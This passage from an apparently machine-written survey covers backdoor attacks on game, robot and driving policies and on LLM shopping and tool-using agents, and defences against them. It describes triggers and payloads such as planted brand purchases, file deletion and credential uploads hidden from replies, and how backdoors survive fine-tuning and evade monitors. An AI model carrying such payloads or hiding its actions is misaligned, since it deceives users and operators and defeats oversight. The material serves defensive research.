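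In a policy-level backdoor, the trigger changes the network's memory, which then produces the payload. Once the victim has started to fail, the attacker can't choose its individual moves or easily stop it, and a new goal requires training a new policy. An action-level backdoor gives the attacker more control. In an example from Ma and colleagues, someone who wants to divert a self-driving car to a supermarket instead of a hospital needs only a new schedule of triggers, each of which forces one turn. However, the attacker has to be able to show the trigger wherever the car has to turn.

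With an action-level backdoor, the trigger and the forced action occur in the same step, so a per-output detector that examines one screen and one action receives both. With BackdooRL, the opponent may trigger the backdoor by pausing at step 5, and the victim may still be stumbling at step 50, when the observation no longer contains the trigger. Altering that observation, as STRIP alters an image, would not remove the trigger's effect on the victim's memory. A defender would have to examine the memory, go back to the earlier steps, or recognise from several actions together that the agent is no longer playing to win.

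This last sign is available only because losing is conspicuous, and an attacker can avoid it by choosing a payload that keeps the score high. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must earn rewards while keeping a separate measure of danger below a limit. In its simplest example, a car has to reach a target on the other side of a hazard. The car normally drives around the hazard, but drives through it when the trigger is present. It reaches the target either way, so a monitor that tracks only the reward would record the triggered run as a success.

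### Fine-tuning on clean games

A buyer who suspects a backdoor might try to remove it by training the policy further on normal games. Wang and colleagues tried this with 1,000 trigger-free games per contest. The last column of the table shows that the triggered victim's win rate rose by 7 to 15 points in three contests. This recovered more than half of the win rate lost to the trigger in the ant race and in Sumo, but only about a fifth in You Shall Not Pass. In the humanoid race, the win rate fell by a further 5 points, perhaps because the network had adapted too closely to the new games. After the first 200 passes over the training games, another 500 changed the win rates by no more than about one point.

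Their explanation is that opponents rarely stand still in normal games, so fine-tuning strengthens the winning behaviour but gives the network few occasions to unlearn its response to the trigger. A defender could include the trigger in the new games, but only after discovering the backdoor.

Action-level backdoors were also hard to remove. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned two of their backdoored policies for between one and five million steps. The attack success rate declined gradually without reaching zero, and ordinary performance hardly changed. They also tried a more aggressive form of fine-tuning that varies the learning rate and works better than the standard form on classifiers. It damaged the agents' ordinary play, which did not recover, and failed to remove the backdoor.

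## Detecting a triggered game or robot policy while it acts

Fine-tuning left most of the backdoors described so far in place. A user who cannot remove a backdoor, or doesn't know whether there is one, can still monitor the policy as it acts and intervene when the trigger takes effect. Defences of this kind differ in how much of a run they use. One that uses a single observation can respond immediately but cannot detect a trigger that has already disappeared, while using complete episodes provides more evidence, but only after the agent has lost.

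### Filtering one observation at a time

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, don't try to detect the trigger at all. Their method filters every observation before it reaches the policy. The defender first records observations from clean play and works out in which directions they vary. In Breakout, the ball, the paddle and the bricks change from screen to screen, while the pixels in the top left corner hardly change. The method keeps the directions with the most variation, which Bharti and colleagues call the safe subspace, and discards the rest. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace and the trigger adds $\delta$ to a clean observation $s$, the policy receives

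$$P(s+\delta) = Ps + P\delta \approx s ,$$

because $P\delta = 0$ for any trigger that lies wholly in the discarded directions.

The method comes with a proof. Given enough clean play, the filtered policy performs within $\epsilon$ of the optimum even when triggers are present. According to Bharti and colleagues, the number of clean interactions this takes is of the order of

$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2},$$

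where $D$ is the number of values in an observation. For four stacked screens of 84 by 84 pixels, a common Atari input, $D$ is 28,224. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the expression comes to about 2.8 trillion. Experiments with the filter use tens of thousands of clean screens, so the proof doesn't account for its success in practice.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same idea to programs that manage radio networks and states the assumptions behind it. The trigger must lie entirely outside the clean subspace, triggered observations must stay within bounds, the policy's output must change gradually with its input, and the defender must be able to collect clean runs. The trigger may depend on everything observed so far, as long as the change it makes to the observation falls in the discarded directions. Eight clean observations were enough for a full recovery in the radio setting.

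The filter's weak assumption is the one about the clean subspace. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a brick missing from the wall in Breakout as the trigger. That particular gap is practically impossible under the game's rules, but bricks disappear all the time in clean play, so the filter keeps the directions in which they vary. The filter removed a white patch in the corner and restored the agent's score, but the score did not recover when the trigger was the missing brick, and changing the size of the subspace made little difference. An opponent who stands still, as in BackdooRL, would probably pass through the filter for the same reason.

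The filter can also worsen play when there is no trigger. In *BehaviorGuard*'s tests on Breakout, it raised the score with the trigger from 33 to 221 but lowered the score without it from 445 to 212.

### Unusual activity inside the policy

A trigger that looks ordinary on the screen may still produce unusual activity in the network. Vyas and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent must get past a river of lava to reach a goal. The trigger was ordinary lava squares that lined up with the river to form a cross, and the payload was to walk into the lava.

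One detector first records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and computes the range containing the middle 96% of each neuron's values. In a new episode, it counts the activations that fall outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. It caught 92% of triggered episodes with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

Those figures come from the best of nine pairs of limits, each tried with 80 alarm thresholds. A defender who has no triggered episodes would have to choose the settings from clean episodes alone, so the detector may perform somewhat worse in use. It takes very little compute to run, but it needs access to the network's internals. It also ignores the order in which activations occur. In a policy with a recurrent memory, the activations might still carry traces of a trigger that has passed, but Vyas and colleagues studied a convolutional network and left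 patterns over time to later work.

### Provoking a failure, or explaining one afterwards

A losing policy can take many steps to detect. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) found that the accumulated reward of BackdooRL-type backdoored players differed clearly from that of normal players only after about 40 steps. Their method therefore examines a stretch of play in test matches before the agent is deployed.

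PolicyCleanse trains an opponent to make the suspect agent do badly. In each match, the opponent plays for a short time (10 steps in the humanoid games, 40 in the ant race), then stands idle for 50 more steps while the method adds up the agent's reward. If the agent collapses during the idle period, it has probably just received a trigger. The opponent then earns a large reward, so it learns to repeat the moves that led to the collapse.

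Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and classified all of them correctly. A single search often finds nothing, since the outcome depends on the starting positions. In the ant race, as few as 11.6% of random starts led to a working trigger. If the starts are independent, 60 of them would find at least one with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.116)^{60} \approx 99.9\% .$$

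A full search of 2,500 training rounds took about six hours. In several games, the triggers it found looked similar to the attacker's, and in every game they differed clearly from ordinary moves.

SHINE waits until the damage has happened. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, start from complete episodes in which the agent did badly, and reason that the trigger is the most likely cause. The method works in three stages:

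1. A statistical model learns to predict the final reward of an episode from its steps. The steps with the greatest weight in that prediction are the ones where the trigger probably appeared.
2. A second procedure hides as much of the observation at those steps as it can without changing the agent's action. Whatever it can't hide is the suspected trigger.
3. The agent retrains with the suspected trigger present until it plays well again, under a constraint that keeps its behaviour on clean observations close to what it was.

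In You Shall Not Pass, this raised the triggered agent's win rate from 17.9% to 48.2% and left its clean win rate almost unchanged (49.8% to 49.5%). Twenty failed episodes were enough to identify a trigger. Yuan and colleagues call the method "postmortem" because it limits future damage but can't prevent failure in the run where the trigger first appears. SHINE also needs failed episodes to explain, and the car that drives through a hazard and still reaches its target wouldn't produce one unless the defender also scores danger.

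### PolicyGuard: borrowed endings

PolicyGuard, the detector by Guo and Huang, uses a Gaussian process, as SHINE does, but scores each step as it happens. For any input, a Gaussian process gives a prediction and a posterior variance, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. The variance is small near training examples and grows with distance from them. PolicyGuard discards the prediction and uses the variance as an anomaly score.

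The defender lets the suspect agent play 20,000 episodes in a clean environment. A recurrent network turns each pair of observation and action into a list of numbers $h_t$, which also summarises all the earlier steps. The similarity between two such summaries is

$$k(h,h') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The full variance formula compares the new step with a set of representative points learned from clean play. With a single such point and no noise, it reduces to

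$$U = 1 - k(h,h')^2 .$$

A step half a length $\ell$ away from the clean point then scores 0.22, and a step two lengths away scores 0.98.

The difficulty is that the model learned from complete episodes. Part of its similarity measure compares the ends of episodes, and a run in progress has no end yet. Guo and Huang fill the gap with endings from clean episodes. At step $t$, the detector takes the real history $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and attaches the remaining steps of a stored clean run $i$:

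$$\tilde X^{(i)} = (x_1,\dots,x_t,\;\tilde x^{(i)}_{t+1},\dots,\tilde x^{(i)}_T).$$

It does this with many stored runs, computes the variance at step $t$ each time, and averages the middle half of the results. The scores were reliable with about 64 or more borrowed endings and got worse with fewer.

Guo and Huang call the method step-level because it scores every step separately, but it is still a prefix detector because each score depends on the whole run up to that step. Two identical stumbles by a humanoid at step 50 can get different scores if one follows an ordinary opening and the other follows a run in which the opponent paused at step 5. A per-output detector would have to give both stumbles the same score.

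The tests covered three Atari games with a TrojDRL patch on the screen and the four BackdooRL contests. Guo and Huang also built a hard-coded version of each attack, in which an if-statement switches from a clean policy to a failing one. Customers who only send observations and receive actions can't see the if-statement. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Detector | Screen patch, trained | Screen patch, hard-coded | Opponent's moves, trained | Opponent's moves, hard-coded |
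|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | 0.500 | – | – |
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

(Neural Cleanse ran in a black-box version in the hard-coded tests.)

STRIP did best on trained patches, where the policy is most like an image classifier, but it needs the policy's action probabilities. On hard-coded attacks, every method that searches for a trigger or alters the input did no better than chance. Guo and Huang explain that there is no learned behaviour for a search to exploit. An if-statement presumably fires only on an exact match, so a near miss produces no response that PolicyCleanse could use to refine its search, and STRIP's blending destroys the pixels that the if-statement checks. PolicyGuard and SHINE examine the agent's behaviour, which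 is much the same whether the backdoor is trained or hard-coded.

PolicyGuard's weakest result was in the ant race with the trained backdoor (0.766), where SHINE scored slightly higher (0.781). But SHINE was given complete episodes, while Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on only the first four steps after the trigger. They chose four because the agents usually needed at least seven bad steps in a row to fail in the Atari games and ten in the contests. An alarm within those four steps leaves time to intervene, but PolicyGuard cannot intervene itself and would have to hand over to a safe default action or another system.

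False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Against Q-Incept, the attack that falsifies the training record, PolicyGuard detected 75.3% of triggered steps in Pong and 79.6% in Breakout, with a false-alarm rate of about 10% in both games. Because that rate applies to each step, a clean episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms, so an operator couldn't stop the game at every one.

Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. This attacker chose failing actions close enough to normal ones to get an ordinary uncertainty score, then tried to train the victim to use them. In the humanoid race and You Shall Not Pass, the attack began to work only when the poison rate exceeded 40%, twice the usual rate. At those rates, the victim's ordinary play suffered and the uncertainty again rose well above normal. The result is encouraging for defending against payloads that have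 to lose a game, because losing quickly requires unusual movements, but it is less reassuring about a payload that uses ordinary movements to pursue the wrong goal.

According to a theorem in the paper, triggered steps get higher scores on average than clean ones. But one of its conditions is that the trigger moves the step's summary further from the representative points of clean play, so the theorem assumes most of what a defender would want to know. The same reasoning applies to any step far from clean play, so a rare but harmless position in the game would also raise the variance. The closest test of this added random noise to the observations. Detection held up while the noise was small and dropped sharply once its magnitude passed 0.2.

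### BehaviorGuard: five suspicious steps in a row

One way to live with frequent false alarms is to wait for several together. The method in *BehaviorGuard* does this with a much simpler score, computed from the probabilities that the policy gives to its possible actions. For each action $k$, the defender records the average probability $\mu_k$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in clean play. The drift score at step $t$ is then

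$$\mathrm{BDS}_t = \frac12\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^{2}.$$

If an action usually has a probability of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a jump to 0.95 alone adds 98 to the score.

The averages don't depend on the state of the game, so a harmless situation with only one sensible move can also produce a high score. The threshold is the 95th percentile of clean scores, so about one clean step in 20 exceeds it. The method therefore intervenes only after five consecutive scores above the threshold. It then has a 50% chance of replacing the policy's action with the one most common at that point in clean runs. Waiting five steps leaves little time to prevent a loss if some agents lose after seven.

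For contests between agents, the method also tracks how abruptly the pattern of scores changes, because an opponent's moves cause a lot of harmless variation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 92% of triggered episodes in You Shall Not Pass, 88% in Sumo and 90% in the ant race, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. Without tracking abrupt changes, it caught about half. These figures are higher than PolicyGuard's, but they are for whole episodes, in which evidence can build up over many steps, while PolicyGuard's are for single steps.

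The score uses only the policy's output, so the shape of the trigger matters little. The researchers tested two sequential triggers. In the first, a patch appeared in the four corners of an Atari screen over four consecutive steps, and the payload began only afterwards. In the second, the members of a cooperating team had to perform a particular series of actions. The researchers measured how much of the lost performance each defence restored, where 1 means a full return to the clean level.

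| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary triggers | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Tampered rewards kept within bounds | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Patch moving round four corners | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sequence of team actions | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the trigger in a clean environment and then removes the backdoor from the policy. Both BIRD and SHINE performed worse when the trigger was spread over time, because each has to reconstruct it, while BehaviorGuard's performance fell only slightly. BehaviorGuard took 19 minutes to calibrate, and playing 1,000 episodes then took 16.2 minutes, compared with 13.8 without the defence. SHINE took almost seven hours in total.

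The researchers say that a new opponent or an updated policy may require recalibration, and that they have not yet tested against an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift small.

### Robots that meet unfamiliar tasks

Video games are repetitive, so a few thousand clean episodes cover most of what an agent will encounter, but a household robot constantly gets new instructions and new objects. *TMT* (2026) studies vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and return a short series of robot movements. Each request to the policy is called a query.

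The study uses three backdoors. In BadVLA, a white patch makes the robot fail its task. In DropVLA, a red dot together with the word "carefully" makes the robot open its gripper. In GoBA, the sight of a particular object makes the robot pick it up and carry it away instead of the object it was asked to move. GoBA is the hardest to recognise because reaching, grasping and lifting are all normal movements and only the goal is wrong.

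TMT has two monitors inside the policy, both trained on clean runs. One examines the numerical form of the images and instruction as they enter the network, and compares it with clean inputs, given the average of the previous query. The other examines how the network processes them. Write $H_\ell$ for the internal values at layer $\ell$. A small predictor $g$ learns how much these values normally change from one layer to the next,

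$$g(H_\ell,\ell) \approx \frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ puts the layers on a common scale. A large prediction error means that the network is processing its input in an unusual way. The detector raises an alarm if either monitor exceeds its threshold.

In the main test, the detector learned from clean runs of three tasks and then monitored seven others. In a second test, it learned from clean runs of every task. The detection and false-alarm rates are per run, and the delay is the average number of queries between the trigger and the alarm in the runs the detector caught.

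| Backdoor | New tasks: detected | False alarms | Delay | Familiar tasks: detected | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 0 | 100% | 1.6% | 0 |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.3 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 3.1 |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 | 100% | 1.3% | 2.4 |

Two other detectors had learned what familiar tasks looked like, and they often flagged harmless runs on new tasks. LogpZO, a method for predicting robot failures, caught 99.6% of GoBA runs on familiar tasks, with a false-alarm rate of 11.6%. On new tasks, it caught 0.3% and flagged 41.4% of the clean runs. The false-alarm rate of RND, another anomaly detector, rose from 3.4% on familiar tasks to 37.4% on new ones.

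TMT's input monitor has a similar weakness. Used alone, it caught 95.4% of GoBA runs on familiar tasks but only 0.6% on new ones. The detection rate of the monitor of layer-to-layer changes fell only from 88.8% to 83.4%, presumably because the way a network processes clean scenes varies less between tasks than the scenes themselves do. Even so, one in twelve clean runs on the new tasks raised a false alarm in the GoBA test.

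The results on new tasks also depend on TMT having already detected the backdoor once on a familiar task. The second monitor watches only one pair of adjacent layers, which TMT chooses after its own scores have flagged and confirmed a triggered run on the familiar task. No person has to label that run as malicious.

History also helps the input monitor detect GoBA. When the researchers removed the previous query, detection on familiar tasks fell from 95.4% to 89.8%, and the average delay rose from 3.1 queries to 6.7.

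GoBA was also tested on a real robot arm, where an aubergine on the table made the robot pick up a knife when its instruction was to put a carrot in a pot. After training on two tasks, TMT caught every triggered run on two others without a false alarm, in 30 runs per task. RND did equally well, so this small test doesn't show which is better. In simulation, once the trigger was known, the backdoored policy could also be retrained to copy its own clean-scene actions in triggered scenes. This raised its success rate with the trigger present from almost zero to between 92% and 96%.

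### What each defence needs

A defence is of little use to someone who can't meet its requirements. A company that buys access to an agent over the internet may see only its actions, while one that downloads a model has the weights but may not have a safe place to run it.

| Defence | Part of the run it reads | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace filter | One observation | Clean play; control over the policy's input |
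| Activation detector | Activations within an episode, in any order | Clean play; the weights |
| TMT | Current and previous query | Clean runs; the policy's internal values; one earlier incident |
| BehaviorGuard | Last five steps (whole episode to judge a policy) | Clean play; action probabilities |
| PolicyGuard | All steps so far | 20,000 clean episodes; observations and actions |
| PolicyCleanse | 60 or 90 steps of a test match | The game, its rewards and an opponent to train |
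| SHINE | Complete failed episodes | Runs that contain the trigger; the ability to retrain |

None of these requires the value network, the part of some agents that estimates $V(s)$ during training. BIRD does, according to Guo and Huang, but a seller doesn't need to include that network with a finished policy.

Most of the methods need an environment that the defender knows is free of triggers. Guo and Huang list SHINE among them, but Yuan and colleagues designed it for an environment that the attacker can also access, because they doubt that most users could build a clean one. For a self-driving car, the clean environment would be a realistic simulator of roads and traffic. Few buyers of a driving policy could build one, so they would have to get it from a specialist firm, and once the firm releases it, attackers can use it too. If triggered episodes get into the recordings of "clean" play,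 a detector that learns from those recordings will treat the attacker's behaviour as normal.

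## Shopping and tool-using agents whose final answer can stay correct

Detectors for games and robots mostly rely on the payload looking unusual. A backdoored language-model agent that shops or calls online tools is harder to detect this way, because each step looks like ordinary work. It can buy a slightly worse pair of shoes, or send a text through a translation service that the attacker controls, in which case the user may still receive a correct translation.

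### Three forms of backdoor

An early systematic account of such attacks came from Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*. They studied agents that write a thought before each action, a common design known as ReAct. In a model that answers at once, an attacker can alter only the answer, but in an agent the attacker can also alter any earlier thought or action. Yang and colleagues distinguished three forms of attack:

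| Form | Trigger | Payload | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | The user asks for sneakers | The agent adds "Adidas" to its first search and chooses only from that brand | Changed |
| Observation-Attack | Adidas sneakers appear in the search results | The agent buys them without considering better offers | Changed |
| Thought-Attack | The user asks for a translation | The agent always uses one particular service, Translate_v3 | Can stay correct |

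In an Observation-Attack, the request contains no trigger, so a filter on user requests would find nothing, and the agent's first search is normal. A trigger in the request can also take effect late. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to delete one file. The agent lists the directory as usual, then decides to delete everything in it.

In a Thought-Attack, the thought is part of the payload, and the trigger in the experiment was the translation request. Later papers sometimes describe the three forms as three places for a trigger instead. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) lists "query-, observation-, and thought-level triggers".

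The stop-sign attacker had to put a sticker on the sign, but the triggers for these agents are ordinary phrases and products. Customers set off the backdoor themselves, so the attacker can profit from people they never interact with.

### How well the attacks worked

Yang and colleagues tested the two shopping attacks on WebShop, a simulated online shop, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The training data came from AgentInstruct, a collection of 1,866 agent runs on six kinds of task, including 351 runs from WebShop. The researchers added as many as 50 tampered runs to this data, then tested each attack on 100 sneaker requests. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's thoughts and actions showed the intended preference for Adidas.

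| Tampered runs | Share of WebShop training data | Query-Attack success | Observation-Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

The agent learned to respond to a word in the request more easily than to a product in a list of results. The 9% in the top row also affects how to read the last column, because an agent without a backdoor sometimes buys Adidas sneakers for good reasons.

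On 200 shopping requests that didn't mention sneakers, the Query-Attack agents bought Adidas products in only 0.5% to 1% of cases. All of those requests were for "shoes", a word close in meaning to the trigger. When the researchers widened the trigger to shirts, boots and other clothing, the attack success rate fell to 68% for the Query-Attack and 61% for the Observation-Attack, probably because the honest training data contained similar requests that ended in other brands.

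Ordinary performance was little help in detecting the backdoors. With 50 tampered runs, the Query-Attack agent averaged 60.8 on shopping requests without the trigger and the Observation-Attack agent averaged 65.1, compared with 58.6 for the clean agent. Results on the five other tasks were mixed. For example, the Query-Attack agent's success on database tasks fell from 28% to 24%.

On sneaker requests, the score fell from 65.4 to 48.3 under the Query-Attack and from 64.5 to 40.0 under the Observation-Attack. Some of the drop comes from the extra training, since agents that received 50 honest sneaker runs instead scored 61.8 and 54.8. The rest comes from worse purchases and from requests the agent never finished because no Adidas shoe had the right size or colour. Yet the backdoored agents completed 94% and 89% of the sneaker requests, more than the clean agent's 86%. An operator who counted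 completed orders would therefore see an improvement, but could notice the decline by scoring purchases separately for each type of product.

The Thought-Attack experiment used about 4,000 training runs from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that require online tools. Eighty of these runs were translations, for which three services were available. As the share of the 80 that used Translate_v3 rose from none to all, the trained agent called that service more often and completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers counted both the runs that used Translate_v3 as their only translator and the runs that called it at least once, since one call is enough to leak a text to an eavesdropper.

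This experiment is weaker evidence of a hidden backdoor than the shopping experiments. Its clean agent was trained without any examples of Translate_v3, so an agent with no backdoor that was trained on all three services would also have used Translate_v3 more often than the clean agent did. The tampered data is also hard to detect, because every run in it is a genuine translation with a working tool.

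### A text defence applied to thoughts

Yang and colleagues tried one existing defence, DAN, which had worked well on text classifiers. It takes the model's internal values $h$ for a piece of text and measures how far they lie from the average $\mu$ of clean texts, after allowing for how much the values normally vary and vary together (the covariance $\Sigma$):

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)} .$$

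A large distance suggests a backdoor. A classifier has one output to examine, but an agent writes a thought at every step, and the defender doesn't know which one the trigger affected. The researchers therefore tested the method on all the agent's thoughts, and separately on only the thought that followed the trigger, which a real defender couldn't identify. They set the threshold so that 5% of clean samples would raise an alarm. The ranges cover two ways of summarising a thought's internal values.

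| | Query-Attack: AUROC | Attacks caught | Observation-Attack: AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected step unknown | 0.74 | 4–5% | 0.62–0.65 | 0% |
| Affected step known | 0.81–0.82 | 9–17% | 0.68–0.69 | 0% |

Despite its AUROC of 0.74, DAN did no better than guessing at this threshold, because a detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of samples would also catch 5% of attacks. Yang and colleagues explain that the payload may be a short phrase inside a long thought, so it hardly changes the average of the internal values. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) found that tests based on token probabilities had similar trouble with agents. Yang and colleagues expected the Thought-Attack to be even harder to detect, but they did not test DAN against it.

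### BadAgent and clean fine-tuning

At about the same time, *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) planted more openly harmful payloads in three agents of 6 to 13 billion parameters. Each agent learned three tasks: managing an operating system, navigating websites and shopping. The payloads made the agents download a hostile program, click an invisible button and buy a planted product. The paper distinguishes active attacks, in which the attacker types the trigger into the request, from passive attacks, in which the trigger is placed in the environment, for example on a web page that the agent will visit.

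With at most 500 poisoned samples, attack success rates ranged from 85% to 100% in the operating system, 91% to 100% on websites and 94% to 100% in the shop. None of the agents carried out the payload on clean inputs. Although the poisoned samples were few, they made up half of the training data for each task, whereas Yang and colleagues poisoned at most an eighth of their WebShop data.

The attack wasn't always well hidden. Wang and colleagues measured the share of ordinary steps that an agent still carried out correctly. In the operating system, this was 61% to 72% on clean requests but only 37% to 69% on triggered ones, so the payload often disrupted the user's task. In the shop, triggered agents still carried out more than 90% of them correctly.

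The researchers then trained the backdoored agents further on clean data, using 30% of the original dataset. The attacks still succeeded in 90% to 100% of triggered cases in the operating system and 92% to 97% in the shop. Success rates were similar whether or not the defender knew which layers of the network the attacker had changed. The test sets held only a tenth of the original data, or about 35 runs for the shop, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

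Both 2024 studies are early and used small models, and Yang and colleagues tried each attack on only one target task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) later supported the finding on fine-tuning, using agents heavily poisoned to leak private information. In simulated customer service, attack success stayed above 90% after training on up to 5,000 clean examples, and in web browsing it stayed at 100%.

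Reinforcement learning on 200 clean customer-service tasks, with a reward for completing the task, raised the agent's task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training tasks contained no trigger. Even if they had, the reward would not have penalised the payload, because an agent can leak the data and still complete the task.

### What a final answer can reveal

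The same problem affects a detector that reads only the final answer. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of final answers when the backdoor is active, and $P_0$ the distribution when it is not. The detector flags some set $A$ of possible answers. Its detection rate is $P_1(A)$ and its false-alarm rate is $P_0(A)$. Total variation distance, which SpecGuard used to compare two models, is the largest difference that any set of answers can produce:

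$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1) = \sup_{A}\,\lvert P_1(A)-P_0(A)\rvert .$$

The detector's own set is one of these, so it follows that

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

The inequality is a standard result in statistics. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) states it for detectors of AI-written essays, and *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) uses the same distance to study backdoors. The inequality holds for any detector that reads only the answer, regardless of its computing power.

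If the distance is 0, the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate, and the detector might as well flag answers at random. If the distance is 0.05, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 6% of attacks. The limit also caps the AUROC. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) points out that the distance bounds the whole curve of detection rates against false-alarm rates. For a distance $d$, the area under the highest possible curve is

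$$\tfrac12 + d - \tfrac{d^2}{2},$$

which is about 0.55 when $d$ is 0.05.

Comparing the two distributions is informative only if the backdoored agent's answers are set against a clean agent's answers to the same requests. Answers to translation requests differ from answers to film queries, and a detector that flagged every translation would catch every Thought-Attack, but it would also flag every translation by a clean agent.

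Nobody has measured that distance for the Thought-Attack. Yang and colleagues showed that the backdoored agent completed about as many tasks as the clean one, which is weaker than showing that their answers had the same distribution. Two translation services may both be correct but favour different wording, which would leave a small trace in the answer.

For the Query-Attack, the distance could be close to 1. With 40 tampered runs, the agent showed a preference for Adidas on every sneaker request, while the clean agent never did. If the purchases followed the same pattern, a detector could separate the two by brand name. The inequality allows perfect detection in that case, but a defender with no reason to suspect the brand wouldn't know to look for it.

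### Detectors that read the actions

The limit doesn't apply to a detector that reads more than the answer. Suppose an honest agent uses each of the three translation services a third of the time, a backdoored one always uses Translate_v3, and all three return identical translations. The distance between the answers is 0, but the distance between the choices of service is

$$1-\tfrac13 = \tfrac23 .$$

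A detector that flags every call to Translate_v3 catches all attacks, with a false-alarm rate of one third. *A Rate-Distortion Based Secrecy System with Side Information at the Decoders* (2014) lists the general property that the distance between complete records is never smaller than the distance between parts of them. Adding the actions to the answer can therefore raise the limit on detection but never lower it.

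A detector may not need the whole run, since one action can show the harm. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to make an extra tool call once the system date reaches 2026. The call sends the user's credentials to the attacker and usually appears beside the call the user needed. The agents made this extra call in at least 99.6% of triggered cases, and in the main test none of their replies mentioned it. An untampered model shown the same call and its result mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time, so the backdoored agents had learned to leave it out.

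A small classifier that checked each tool call in isolation caught every one of these uploads, but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. The researchers then passed the calls it rated most dangerous to a language model, which used the conversation to assess whether the user's request justified them. This cut the false-alarm rate to 1.73% and still caught every upload. The average delay was about half a second per call, compared with 4 milliseconds for the classifier alone. Every test used the same malicious call, so the perfect detection rate applies to one payload in many conversations.

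General-purpose safety filters did much worse in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. Four filters screened training runs into which the researchers had directly inserted malicious actions, and caught between 0% and 7.8%. The filter that caught 7.8% also flagged 51.8% of harmless customer-service data, because ordinary tasks there contain addresses and card numbers. On web-browsing runs where an instruction planted on the page had caused the malicious action, one filter caught 69.3% with no false alarms, perhaps because the planted instruction was still in the text. The other three caught at most 6.6%. Attacks still succeeded 85% to 100% of the time against two filters that checked the observations and actions of running agents. Uploading credentials to a storage address is suspicious almost anywhere, but a customer-service agent handles personal data all day, and the only thing wrong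 with a malicious action may be where it sends the data.

The call to Translate_v3 is even harder to recognise as harmful, because it sends text that needs translating to a translation service. A detector that reads the call can recognise the harm only if the defender already distrusts that service. An operator who keeps a list of approved services could block the call without detecting any backdoor.

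### ReAgent: comparing thoughts, actions and the request

Defences designed for backdoored agents are still comparatively scarce, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026). *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the first, ReAgent. It looks for contradictions between the user's request, the agent's written thoughts and its actions, and it doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

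The method makes two checks:

1. At every step, the execution check asks whether the action matches the thought. If the thought is to read a log file and the command also deletes other files, the check raises an alarm.
2. When the task is finished, the planning check has the model reconstruct the user's request from the agent's thoughts, and asks whether the reconstruction matches the real request. If the user asked for a salary update and the reconstruction adds that the employees should be deleted, it raises an alarm.

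The execution check judges one step at a time, so it is a per-output detector. The planning check is a trajectory-level detector, but it runs only after the agent has finished. The agent's own language model performs both checks and writes an explanation that the user can read.

Li and colleagues tested the method on agents that managed an operating system, a database and purchases in WebShop. The payloads were to delete text files, delete rows from the table being updated, and buy Adidas sneakers. Each backdoor had one version in which only the agent's action was malicious and another in which the agent also wrote the malicious intention into its thought. They poisoned half of the training data.

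For comparison, they tried rephrasing the user's request, pruning the fifth of the model's parameters closest to zero, and SelfCheckGPT, which generates several responses and checks whether they agree. The table shows the percentage of attacks that got past each defence, with false-alarm rates in brackets. The figures are averages over three language models, or two for pruning. Rephrasing and pruning raised no false alarms.

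| Task and backdoor | Rephrasing | Pruning | SelfCheckGPT | ReAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system, thought and action | 51% | 72% | 61% (24%) | 27% (4%) |
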